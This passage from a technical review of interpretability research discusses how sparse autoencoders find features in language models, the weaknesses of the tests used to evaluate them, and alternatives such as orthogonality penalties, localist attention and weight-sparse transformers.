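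*A is for Absorption* shows the same effect in a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

An autoencoder can also merge independent features that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into one unit for red triangles. Or it can split one feature among several units. A unit's name may therefore describe most of the texts that activate it without identifying what the language model represents.

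The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared the directions from autoencoders with different starting weights. Some had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, while others, called orphans, had none. Many orphans were easy to interpret, so each run had probably missed interpretable features that another run found.

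*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) argues that if a fixed set of basic features exists, larger autoencoders should recover more of it. The paper found a set of stable features that grew with autoencoder size in two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Stability across runs is good evidence that a feature comes from the model and isn't arbitrary, though absorption could also recur in every run.

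### Tests that near-random directions almost pass

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these came close to only 3. The fourth type, which keeps only the K largest activations for each input, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

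In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. This test is demanding because with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference on a simple readout is about 0.45 times the strength of a feature. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 times.

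For real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the reconstruction explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description of a unit predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
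| How well single units detect known properties, such as a text's language | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the near-random versions, training could still move every direction a long way towards something useful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, while random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

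Completely fixed random directions, a stricter comparison, explained only 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts. But they matched the trained autoencoder at detecting properties in one setting, with a score of 0.70, perhaps because some of the tens of thousands of units will fit any property by chance. The tests therefore give some information, but a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

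### Penalising overlap between the learned directions

Absorption made two orthogonal features look similar, so one remedy is to penalise similarity. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on high cosines between learned directions to the training loss. In the "short" example, the penalty pushes the two directions back towards s and w. The method is intended to reduce both absorption and the merging of independent features.

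Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a similar penalty to make changes more precise. They prove a limit on how far the model's output can depart from the intended result after a change of size δ. Part of this limit is proportional to δ² times the sum of the squared overlaps with the other directions, as expected from the formula at the start of this section.

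They placed an autoencoder with 65,536 units in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, fixed its directions and retrained other parts of the model around it on mathematics problems. In 3,960 test cases, they then replaced the unit for one first name with the unit for another. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. When they replaced the unit for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

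The improvement in side effects was smaller. The score for how much of the original text remained after the swap was 0.773 with the strongest penalty, 0.763 with no penalty, and 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties. The experiment is an easy test of isolation, since changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic. Because the language model adapted to the autoencoder, the result doesn't show that the penalty finds better features in an unchanged model.

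Borobia and colleagues' results suggest that low overlap is poor evidence that the directions are correct. For an autoencoder of this size, even random directions have an average squared overlap only about 4% above the lowest possible value.

The penalty does harm if the directions of the true features overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a strong penalty makes the autoencoder learn (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second feature then activates both units, at strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, so the first unit activates even when the first feature is absent. The directions for the months in Prieto and colleagues' network overlap in this way, and the overlap reflects real associations.

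Several variants try to penalise only the harmful overlap:

- *C²R* (2026) objects that *OrtSAE*'s uniform penalty can destroy rare features. Reconstruction errors on a rare feature add little to the loss, so little holds its direction in place. *C²R* instead scales the penalty by how strongly the units are active.
- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects one unit at a time, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next unit in what remains. It aims to limit interference between levels of a hierarchy while allowing overlap within a level.
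- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes the readout vector of each general feature orthogonal to the directions of the others, and lets the directions themselves overlap.

Garg and colleagues identified the last condition as necessary for reading features without interference. But the absorbed code for "short" also satisfies it, because s − w is orthogonal to s + w, so removing interference between the learned features doesn't show that they are the right ones.

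### Language models with a locality setting

We can also try to train a network that is readable from the start, instead of recoding a finished one. In *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, Joachim Diederich (2025) proposes "localist" language models with an adjustable setting, the locality dial. The paper defines localist representations as ones in which units or groups of units correspond to distinct, interpretable concepts, but the method acts on attention.

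Each layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, and researchers call the cue that each one compares with the keys a query. Diederich divides the input into blocks and adds a penalty to the training loss:

the sum of α(|W_Q,ᵢ| + |W_K,ᵢ|) over all heads and blocks i

W_Q,ᵢ and W_K,ᵢ are the query and key weights for block i, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large α can push all the weights in a group to zero, which is meant to confine attention to the relevant block, while a small α is meant to let the model attend anywhere.

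Diederich derives a value of α above which attention outside the correct block should be at most about e^(−δ/τ), where δ is the margin by which the correct keys outscore all others and τ controls how sharply attention favours the best match. With the suggested localist settings of δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the bound is about 2 in a billion. But it follows from the assumed margin alone, so the proof doesn't show that the penalty creates such a margin. Applying the penalty to blocks of positions is also problematic, because an ordinary Transformer uses the same query and key weights at every position.

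Diederich (2025), in *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, tested the idea on Wikipedia text with a two-layer Transformer of about 23 million parameters. Each block was five consecutive tokens. The entropy of attention measures how widely it spreads. The third column converts it into the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy:

| Locality setting | Attention entropy (bits) | Equivalent positions | Next words correct | Perplexity |
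|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (most local) | 5.36 | 41 | 79.4% | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 76.6% | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 84.7% | 4.65 |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 84.9% | 4.67 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 7.18 | 145 | 84.1% | 4.66 |

Diederich concludes that a setting of 0.6 best balances accuracy and interpretability. At that setting, however, attention is almost as spread out as without the penalty, and the difference in accuracy is within the variation between runs. Even the most local setting spreads attention over the equivalent of 41 positions, far more than a five-token block. An accuracy near 85% is also surprisingly high for any language model on ordinary text, especially one this small. This suggests a flaw in the test, such as the next word leaking into the input.

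In a second experiment, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a single book. The blocks now followed changes in meaning between neighbouring tokens, and the penalty applied directly to attention across block boundaries. A uniform penalty raised perplexity from 7.57 to 9.27. A penalty concentrated in the last layers raised it only to 7.87, but changed attention little. The share of attention that stayed within blocks rose from 12% to 19%, compared with 51% under the uniform penalty, and the entropy of attention was 2.43 bits, compared with 2.42 without a penalty.

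Diederich acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people understand these models better. The experiments also used a separately trained model for each setting, so they don't show that one can change the setting after training.

Restricting attention to blocks doesn't produce a localist code for concepts in either of the main senses. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* defines the blocks as sets of positions in the text. Attention determines which positions exchange information, but not how the activations at each position represent it. Even if every token attended only to itself, the patterns for "cat" and "dog" could overlap, and each could involve every unit. Conversely, a model with one unit per concept could attend to the whole text.

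The attention weights could form a localist code for blocks. If the weights for two blocks share no positions, their inner product is zero, which meets Blank's definition. But the same five positions hold different words in every text, so this code would identify positions rather than concepts. In the experiments, attention wasn't concentrated enough to form even this code.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

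Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the weights throughout the network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training continues. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit has few connections, so spreading a concept over many units uses up more of the limited number of nonzero weights.

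They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still perform it when all other units were held at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (where almost all weights are nonzero) with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance.

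The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. If both units responded with equal strength, the patterns for double and single marks would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. This is a rotated code for the marks, but both units are still easy to interpret, because one shows that a quotation mark is present and the other shows which kind it is. A network can therefore be readable without having one unit per entity, if its units stand for useful properties.

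Gao and colleagues also correctly predicted new mistakes from a model's circuit, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a unit. The circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

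Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. This remains difficult, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026. Even in the sparse models, some concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several units that also did other things.

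*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can also explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

Limiting activations may take fewer resources than limiting weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the most active units in each block between the attention layers, and a moderate increase in width made up for the loss in performance. Predictions of when these units were active, based on written descriptions of them, scored 0.866. The near-random autoencoders reached a similar score on this kind of test, so the score alone is weak evidence. But these units are part of the language model itself, so there is no need to ask whether a separate autoencoder has found features that the model uses.

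### Features with more than one dimension

People who aim for one unit per feature assume that a feature has one direction and varies only in strength. The months in Prieto and colleagues' network form a circle, which needs two dimensions. Twelve evenly spaced directions on a circle are 30 degrees apart, so neighbouring months have an overlap of 0.87. An autoencoder can give each month its own unit, but the resulting one-hot patterns are orthogonal, so they no longer show that January is next to February. The order remains only in the decoder's directions. Two units for the circle's coordinates would keep the order, but neither would stand for a month.

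A penalty on overlap makes this worse. Twelve directions in a plane must have a total squared overlap of at least 60, and spacing them evenly around a circle reaches this minimum. The penalty can fall further only if the directions leave the plane and stop matching the months.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of activations into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. It describes an activation by the region it belongs to and its position within that region. The choice of region resembles a one-hot code, while the position within it is distributed. Rotating a region's ten directions together leaves the model of that region unchanged, so there are no privileged axes that people could name one by one.

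In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, some regions covered a single word, such as "in", and others a broad theme, such as films. By comparison, an average of 75% of the active autoencoder units in the experiments had no clear interpretation in context. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the models better than using autoencoder units. But some concepts, such as emotions, covered several neighbouring regions, so someone who wants to find or change such a concept has to decide which regions belong to it.
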